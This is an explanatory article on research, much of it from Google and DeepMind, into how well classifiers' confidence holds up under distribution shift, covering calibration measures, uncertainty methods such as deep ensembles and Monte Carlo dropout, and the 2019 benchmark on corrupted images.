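# Google research on predictive uncertainty and underspecification under distribution shift

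## Background: distribution shift and how confidence is scored

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or eye scans into healthy and diseased. Its developers usually test it on held-out data, which are examples they collected together with the training data and then set aside. In use, the classifier may receive data that differ from the training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Snoek and Nado (2020), in the Google blog post *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list blurring camera lenses, degrading sensors and changing topics online among the ordinary causes. Accuracy usually drops under shift, and the people relying on the classifier may not notice, because new data normally arrive without labels to check against. But most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, which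 could serve as a warning if it fell whenever accuracy fell.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes two uses for a warning that a network has low confidence. A self-driving car could rely on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnostic system could pass the patient to a doctor. Both safeguards fail if the network is confident but wrong.

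Much of the work on this problem between 2017 and 2022 came from Google Research, including its Google Brain group, and from DeepMind, a separate laboratory under the same parent company. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), at DeepMind, proposed training several networks separately and averaging their predicted probabilities in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2017. Guo and colleagues at Cornell University published their study of overconfident networks the same year. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), by eight researchers from Google Research and one from DeepMind, compared the available methods on shifted data and found that stated confidence becomes less reliable as the shift grows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine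 Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), by a team of forty, most of them at Google, reported that networks with equal test scores can behave very differently on new data. It was released in November 2020 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022; Zachary Nado and D. Sculley worked on both this paper and the 2019 comparison. Also in 2020, Jeremiah Liu and colleagues at Google proposed a way to get good uncertainty estimates from a single network, and by 2022 the Google researchers were testing large pretrained models. Outside Google, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) examined the question in its title.

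### From raw scores to a tested model

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes it computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the network's confidence. Softmax only rescales scores and doesn't guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, so this has to be measured.

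Training adjusts the weights to lower an error measure, the loss, on the training data. Chance affects at least the starting weights and the order of the examples. A random seed fixes both, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. Training often has two stages. Pretraining uses a large, general collection of data, and fine-tuning is a shorter round on data for the task at hand. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, mention an image model that Google pretrained on 300 million pictures. With such a model, a researcher can vary the seed at the fine-tuning stage alone. The whole procedure, from training data to a validated model, is called a pipeline.

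Pipelines nearly always end with an in-distribution test, which uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues treat a good result as a contract about average performance on future data from that source. It does not cover data from other sources, and performance on a small group of inputs can still be much worse than the average.

### Kinds of shift

The mildest case is an altered input that keeps its label, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. Formally, the distribution of inputs changes, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x)$, while the relation of labels to inputs, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls this covariate shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then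 used at night. As another example, Snoek and Nado note that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays reached very different accuracy at hospitals whose images they had not seen in training, partly because hospitals take and process images in subtly different ways.

A second possibility is that the inputs are all of familiar kinds but their proportions change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, write the data as a mixture of groups, or domains:

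$$P = \sum_{d} q_d\, P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution within group $d$ and $q_d$ is that group's share. A change in the shares alone can change the accuracy. In one of their examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If a user had images from only these two regions, with nine American images for every African one, overall accuracy would be about 53%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be about 35%, even with no new kinds of image.

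In the most extreme case, an input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Snoek and Nado imagine a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. No answer can be right, but the softmax probabilities must still add up to one. The best available output spreads them evenly, which makes confidence as low as possible. Because accuracy has no useful meaning here, researchers can only check whether the probabilities spread out.

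Real shifts often mix these cases. The satellite data in WILDS change both over time and in regional make-up, and a group may appear so rarely in the training data that it is practically new. Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. Snoek and Nado use it for data that the training set does not represent at all, such as the airplane, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for any difference between training and test distributions.

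### The image datasets and their corrupted copies

Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition, begun in 2010, that made ImageNet the standard test of image recognition. Researchers usually report results on the competition's validation set of 50,000 images, according to *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018).

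To study shift in a controlled way, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made damaged copies of these images by computer. They called the results ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. The main set has 15 types of corruption in four families:

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
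| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera, rapid approach |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

Each of the 15 types comes at five intensities, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 versions of every image. The ImageNet validation set yields 3.75 million pictures this way. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra types, including Gaussian blur, for developers to tune on. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, including Gaussian blur, which gave them 80 combinations of type and intensity.

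Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because testing a network on fog it was trained on gives little information about how it would handle corruptions it hasn't seen. They also measure average performance over common corruptions, whereas in research on adversarial examples an attacker searches for the small change that does the most harm.

The design lets experimenters take the same photograph with the same label, increase one kind of damage, and measure how accuracy and confidence change. The drawback is that these shifts are less realistic. Koh and colleagues point to studies in which robustness to image corruptions did not carry over to shifts between real datasets, and to one method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence about how a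 model handles noise, blur and weather, but only weak evidence about how it would perform on images from a new hospital.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. With $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

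$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set can check this for every value of $p$, so the usual approach sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin $B_m$ one computes the share of correct predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

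$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 sharp images with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 90 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Blurring the images lowers confidence to 0.85, but only 60 predictions are now right, so the gap is 0.25. Confidence fell by only 0.05 while accuracy fell by 0.30, and a user who saw only the confidence would conclude that little had happened.

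A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, as Ovadia and colleagues note, but its predictions contain no information about any particular image. With ten equally common classes, its confidence is always 0.1, and it is right one time in ten whichever class it names. Its ECE stays at zero however heavily the images are blurred, as long as the mix of classes does not change.

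### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Researchers therefore report ECE alongside proper scoring rules, an idea that meteorologists developed to judge weather forecasts. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Such a rule responds to calibration and also to how well the forecasts tell one case from another. The two common ones are the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Let $t_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. For a single prediction,

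$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. Both are averages over the test set in practice, and lower is better. The classifier that always outputs 0.1 for each of ten classes has a Brier score of 0.90 and an NLL of 2.30. A classifier that is always right with full confidence scores zero on both.

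The example with the blurred images shows how the measures differ. Assume that there are only two classes, and add a third column for a network that is just as inaccurate on the blurred images but has an appropriate confidence of 0.60:

| | Sharp, confidence 0.90 | Blurred, confidence 0.85 | Blurred, confidence 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.605 | 0.48 |
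| NLL | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Lost accuracy alone raises the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.48. Overconfidence adds the remaining 0.125, which equals $2 \times 0.25^2$, the squared calibration gap summed over the two classes. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof that any proper score splits this way, into a calibration error and a remainder that no recalibration of the same predictions can remove. If the two classes are equally common, the scores in the middle column are also worse than those of a model with no information, which would answer 0.5 every time and get a Brier score of 0.50 and an NLL of 0.69.

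Neither rule is ideal. The NLL gives great weight to rare, very bad predictions, since a single prediction that assigns the true class a probability near zero can raise the score almost without limit. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but Ovadia and colleagues warn that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Brier scores from different papers are also not always comparable, because some papers divide the score by the number of classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do this, which is why they report values of around 0.0003 on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues print the divided formula, but the ImageNet values in their tables, roughly 0.5 to 0.9, can only be undivided sums.

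The NLL is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, which helps to explain why they become overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, while a small network of an older design was close to calibrated. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct classes closer to 1. During part of one training run, the network's probabilities on test images became less reliable, as measured by the NLL, while its error on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. According to Berta and colleagues, later network designs have only partly corrected this overconfidence.

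### How far to trust the ECE

ECE remains the most widely used measure of calibration, as Chatterjee and Barber (2026) observe in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, but it can be too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE although every prediction in it is off by 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes the same problem. ECE estimates also tend to be too high for a different reason. In a finite sample, chance produces some gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin, even for a perfectly calibrated model, and these gaps add up because the formula takes their absolute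 values.

The choice of bins can also change the ranking of methods. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared rankings of correction techniques for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The average rank correlation was 0.59 for measures whose bins adapt to the data and 0.37 for measures with evenly spaced bins. Finer bins or more data do not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that, for any method of estimating squared ECE in two-class problems and any sample size, there is some distribution of data on which the average estimate misses by at least $c(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is a value inside the range of the model's outputs. This bound is 0.125 at $c = 0.5$. They add that estimation works well when the calibration gap varies smoothly with confidence, which they take to be the usual case.

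This probably matters less than it sounds for comparisons under shift. In a bin of 1,000 images, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 0.016, so sampling error does not explain a gap of 0.25. Differences between two methods in the third decimal place mean little, and a ranking is more reliable when the Brier score and the NLL give the same order.

### Entropy and the option to abstain

All these scores need true labels, and an image of no known class has none. For such inputs researchers look at how spread out the predicted probabilities are, which the entropy measures:

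$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and then showed them letters (NotMNIST). A good method should give low entropy on the digits and high entropy on the letters. Entropy doesn't measure correctness, though, and a classifier that always outputs the class frequencies has high entropy on every input.

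When a system may decline to answer, the most practical measure is accuracy above a confidence threshold. The user picks a threshold $\tau$, keeps only predictions whose confidence is at least $\tau$, and sends the rest to a person or a simpler model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the kept predictions against $\tau$ on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Accuracy should rise with $\tau$, and a user who needs a given accuracy can read the threshold off the curve. The number of predictions kept must also be considered, because a system can easily be accurate if it answers only one question in a thousand.

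Suppose a clinic sets the confidence threshold at 0.80 after testing on sharp images. All 100 sharp images pass, and 90 of the answers are right. After the blur, confidence is 0.85, so all 100 images pass again, but 40 of the answers are wrong. If confidence had fallen to 0.60, all the blurred images would have gone to a doctor. The clinic could avoid the errors by raising the threshold to 0.88, but it would need labelled blurred images to find that out, and it had none when it chose the threshold.

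## How the compared methods produce uncertainty

Ovadia and colleagues compared a plain softmax network with six alternatives: temperature scaling, two approximations to a Bayesian neural network (variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout), versions of both that take less compute and change only the final layer, and deep ensembles. All seven output class probabilities, so the same scores apply to each. They left out methods with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, partly because some of those detectors need examples of unfamiliar data in advance.

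### Noise and limited data

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. A smudged digit may look equally like a 1 and a 7, so even a perfect model would assign each a probability of 0.5. Or the training data may contain too few examples of some kind of input to determine how to label it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) calls uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from limited data epistemic. Collecting more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

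A plain softmax network can represent noise in the labels. If half the smudged digits in the training data have the label 1 and half the label 7, the loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. But training produces a single setting of the weights. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) points out that the resulting probabilities ignore uncertainty about those weights. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a two-class example in which the fitted raw score keeps rising beyond the range of the training data, and softmax turns it into a probability of 1 at a point where there were no data. Many other curves fit the training points equally well and would give a different answer there. A method that uses several such curves can detect where they disagree.

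### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses only one network and leaves its weights alone. Guo and colleagues divide every raw score by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing the scores by a temperature of $T = 2$ gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order of the classes is the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it.

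To choose $T$, one runs the trained network on held-out labelled data and picks the value with the lowest NLL, which takes a fraction of a second. This single parameter corrected most of the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had measured. The ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the raw scores by a fitted matrix, did much worse. On CIFAR-100, it had to fit about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 held-out images, and it raised the ECE to 25.5%.

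Mattei and Loureiro (2026) later proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always raises the entropy, unless all classes are tied, and that no other correction that is linear in the raw scores leaves every predicted class unchanged. They also point out that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fitted correction makes every prediction completely certain. A network can easily get a perfect score by luck when the held-out set is small.

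Their analysis also helps explain why the method has trouble with shift. At the fitted temperature, the average entropy of the predictions equals the NLL on the held-out data, so the network is on average as uncertain as it should be on that data. Blurring the images raises the NLL, but $T$ stays the same. An image with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 gets a confidence of 0.74 whether it is sharp or blurred. Confidence falls only if the blur brings the raw scores closer together. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution.

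With two classes, scaling also cannot change how the inputs rank by confidence, although it changes the confidence values. A clinic that sends a doctor the tenth of its cases with the lowest confidence would send the same patients with or without scaling.

### Variational inference

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ into the posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, which gives high probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Predictions average over the posterior:

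$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The sum on the right uses $S$ settings of the weights drawn at random from the posterior. If these settings predict different classes for an input, the average spreads its probability over several classes. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, so all practical methods approximate it.

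Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training looks for the values that maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data:

$$\log p(D) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

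The expectation is the usual training loss with the sign reversed, averaged over weights drawn from $q$, so it is higher when those weights predict the training labels well. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

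The penalty grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so a weight's distribution becomes narrow only where precision improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Weights that the data barely constrain keep wide distributions. Each new training example adds to the expectation but not to the penalty, so more data generally narrow the distributions.

In each training step, the program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight, sets $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, computes the loss with these weights, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent. Simple implementations save computation by using the same random weights for a whole batch of examples, which makes the gradients noisy. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) introduced an efficient way to give each example nearly independent random changes to the weights in *Flipout*, and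 Ovadia and colleagues used this method. At prediction time, they drew new weights for each input 300 times on MNIST and 128 times on CIFAR-10, then averaged the probabilities.

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) note in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* that variational inference has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty. One cause is the assumption that the weights are independent. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best-fitting independent Gaussians each have a variance of only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The method is also hard to apply to deep networks. To train one on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network random, removed a standard normalisation step and tuned the starting values carefully.

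### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that randomly sets units' outputs to zero during each training pass. Each unit has a fixed probability of being dropped, such as 0.1 or 0.5, which keeps the network from depending too much on particular combinations of units. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The program runs the same input through the network many times, with different units set to zero each time, and averages the probabilities. This works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout.

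They illustrated it with a digit classifier and twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. They made 100 passes per image. Near the middle of the series, the probabilities of the leading classes varied between passes across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have shown high confidence in the wrong digit.

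Gal and Ghahramani justify the averaging by showing that dropout training approximately maximises a variational bound, with a $q$ that randomly sets whole columns of the weight matrices to zero. Others doubt that the result resembles a posterior. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whereas a posterior would narrow. The paper concedes that the case is somewhat contrived, but the dropout rate does not depend on the data in general, which is the underlying reason for the result.

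Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise a similar objection and find it more natural to view dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. The objection is weaker for the 2019 comparison, because Ovadia and colleagues tuned the dropout rate on held-out data for every dataset except ImageNet. But the held-out data was in-distribution, so the overall amount of randomness may still be wrong for shifted data.

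### Last-layer variants

Making only the final layer random takes much less computation. Riquelme and colleagues, at Google Brain, trained a network in the ordinary way, took the outputs of its last hidden layer as fixed features, and fitted a Bayesian linear regression to them. The posterior of such a small linear model can be computed exactly. They tested the method on problems where a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. On these problems, it was more robust and easier to tune than methods that learn the features and the uncertainty together.

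Ovadia and colleagues also estimated uncertainty only in the final layer, but used the approximate methods to do it. One variant applies variational inference only to that layer's weights, and the other applies dropout only to the units that feed it. Both run the rest of the network once per input and repeat only the small final computation.

The drawback is that all the sampled final layers use the same features. Suppose the earlier layers turn a foggy photograph of a wolf into nearly the same features as a clear photograph of a dog. Each sampled final layer then makes nearly the same prediction for both photographs, so the predictions for the wolf vary across samples about as much as those for the dog.

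### Deep ensembles

The method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed at DeepMind needs no distribution over weights. Their recipe is:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule. The NLL is one, so most classifiers need no change.
2. Give $M$ copies of the network different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the full training set, with the examples in a different random order.
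4. For a new input, average the predicted probabilities: $p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$.

If three networks choosing between two classes give the first class probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, the average is 0.94. If they give it 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65. Each network in the second case is at least 90% confident in its own answer, so the uncertainty would not show in any single network's output.

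An ensemble is most useful when its members are individually accurate but make different mistakes. To get this variety in decision-tree ensembles, people often train each tree on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling is unnecessary for neural networks because training them from different starting weights already leads to different solutions. In the DeepMind experiments, resampling made the results worse.

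The original recipe also included adversarial training as an optional step. This step copies each training example, changes the copy slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the network to give both the same label. It was meant to make predictions vary smoothly around the training data. Adversarial training helped on MNIST, but on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it helped a single network only slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

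On ImageNet, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, while the NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and 0.79. Five networks gave almost 90% of the error reduction that ten did. In the test with digits and letters, adding networks raised the entropy on letters much faster than adding dropout passes did, and dropout still gave near-certain answers for some letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Ensembles were also less overconfident than dropout when trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images.

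Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles on ten regression datasets, where the evidence for them is weaker. Their NLL was better than dropout's or about equal, but their point predictions were slightly worse on some datasets. The dropout results came from an early version of Gal and Ghahramani's paper, and a note later added to that paper reports considerable gains from longer training, so the ensembles' advantage is probably overstated.

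### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Averaged probabilities mix noise with disagreement. The most widely used way to separate them, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) sets out, splits the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\bar p\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

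Here $\bar p$ is the average of the members' predictions $p_m$. The mutual information $I$ between the prediction and the choice of member measures disagreement, and equals the entropy of $\bar p$ minus the members' average entropy. For the three networks that agree, the entropy of $\bar p$ is 0.23, of which disagreement contributes less than 0.001. For the three that disagree, it is 0.65, of which disagreement contributes 0.36. A plain network has only one member, so its disagreement is always zero, with or without temperature scaling. Dropout, variational inference, their last-layer variants and ensembles can all produce a positive value, and in this sense can express uncertainty from limited data.

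Deep ensembles express uncertainty incompletely. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that all members of an ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects the random seeds but not how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data. To measure the shortfall, they used an artificial problem with one input variable, for which they could draw as many datasets as they liked. They trained 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 datasets, and the predictions of an ordinary ensemble of ten varied less than those of the 200 networks.

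Jiménez and colleagues also found a worse failure in a region where the true curve was hard to learn and had almost no noise. All the ensemble members made similar errors there, so their predictions differed little, and the ensemble's estimate of noise in the data included those errors. They saw the same problems on a real dataset, though that task was also to predict a number. They recommend treating uncertainty estimates based on differences between members as lower bounds.

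The split is open to dispute, and according to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), the literature now has many competing definitions of both kinds of uncertainty. The dispute doesn't affect the 2019 comparison, which scores only the averaged probabilities.

### Compute and storage

Ovadia and colleagues also list how much compute and memory each method needs. In the table, $m$ is the amount for the full network, $d$ is the amount for its last layer, and $k$ is the number of samples or ensemble members. The example columns set a plain network to 1 and assume that $k = 10$ and that the last layer accounts for 5% of the network.

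| Method | Compute per prediction | Storage | Example: compute | Example: storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | $m$ | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | $m$ | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m$ | 1.45 | 1 |
| Last-layer variational inference | $m + d(k-1)$ | $m + d$ | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $mk$ | $m$ | 10 | 1 |
| Variational inference | $mk$ | $2m$ | 10 | 2 |
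| Deep ensemble | $mk$ | $mk$ | 10 | 10 |

By these formulas, ensembles appear to need the most resources if $k$ is the same for every method, but $k$ varied between methods in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 dropout passes but only ten ensemble members, so dropout used almost 13 times as much compute per prediction. They found diminishing returns beyond about five passes or five networks, so neither number was necessary. At five each, the two methods need the same compute per prediction, but the ensemble needs five times the storage.

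The methods differ more in how much computation training takes. Dropout training drops one random set of units per example, so it takes about as much computation as training a plain network, while an ensemble of five networks needs five complete training runs. These runs are independent, so a developer with enough machines can do them all at once, in the time it takes to train one network.

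## The 2019 benchmark of uncertainty under shift

Before 2019, researchers mostly tested these methods on in-distribution data or on inputs from none of the classes the model was trained on, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. Ovadia and colleagues studied the cases in between, where inputs still have a right answer but are increasingly far from the training data. They asked how trustworthy each method's probabilities are under shift, whether good calibration on the in-distribution test carries over, and whether any method's confidence stays in line with its accuracy across many kinds of data.

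### Models, tuning and shifts

The benchmark covers six datasets. On each one, all methods use the same basic network, so differences in the results come mainly from how the methods estimate uncertainty.

| Data | Network | Shifted inputs with a known label | Inputs of no known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet, a small image network | rotations of 15° to 180°, sideways moves of 2 to 14 pixels | NotMNIST letters |
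| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet | 50-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | none |
| Newsgroup posts | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | none | posts from ten other newsgroups, unrelated text |
| Ad clicks | three hidden layers | 5% to 95% of category values scrambled | none |
| Bacterial DNA | small convolutional network | none | 60 unknown bacterial classes |

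On every dataset but ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues used an automatic search to tune each method's settings, such as the learning rate and dropout rate, to maximize log-likelihood on held-out data from the training source (10,000 examples for MNIST and CIFAR-10). They preferred log-likelihood to accuracy because it is a proper scoring rule. Each ensemble consisted of ten ordinary networks, trained without the optional adversarial training in the original method.

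Ideally, a method's ECE would stay the same at every intensity of shift, with confidence falling as much as accuracy. The researchers released their code and all the models' predictions, so others could compute new scores without retraining the models.

### Rotated and shifted digits

Ovadia and colleagues rotated the MNIST digits in steps of 15°. In a separate test, they shifted the digits sideways in steps of two pixels, and any part that left one side of the image reappeared on the other. They repeated the training ten times.

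Accuracy fell steeply and by similar amounts for all seven methods, but their Brier scores differed more. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered test digits, yet under heavy shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin because it was less confident. It also made the fewest confident errors when the digits were rotated by 60°. Choosing a method by test accuracy would therefore have ruled out the one that performed best under shift.

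Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on the ordinary test digits, but under shift its Brier score was better than the plain network's and worse than nearly all the others. On the NotMNIST letters, where no answer can be right, most methods were still highly confident, and variational inference was again less so. The largest rotations are a slightly odd test because a 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9 but keeps its old label, so even a perfect reader of digits would make errors.

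The result for variational inference did not carry over to the other datasets. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked whether the MNIST result was a fluke. In a reply published with the reviews, Ovadia and colleagues said they knew of no version of the method that reached both competitive accuracy and reliable uncertainty on anything bigger than MNIST. They blamed optimisation difficulties, including the choice of starting values and priors. They also suggested that the method may work well only where the network can represent the true relation between inputs and labels almost perfectly. That is plausible for MNIST, on which networks reach over 99% accuracy. They proposed to check this by shrinking the MNIST network until it was less accurate.

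### Corrupted photographs

The most detailed results are for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the quartiles of each method's ECE across the 80 combinations of corruption and intensity.

| ECE across corruptions | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
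| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

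Calibration got worse for every method as the damage increased. On the worst quarter of the ImageNet versions, the plain network's confidence and accuracy differed by at least 0.164 on average. The ensemble's differed by at least 0.053, about two thirds less. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the gap was at least 0.288 for the plain network and at least 0.110 for the ensemble. Even the ensemble's gap is large for anyone who relies on a confidence threshold.

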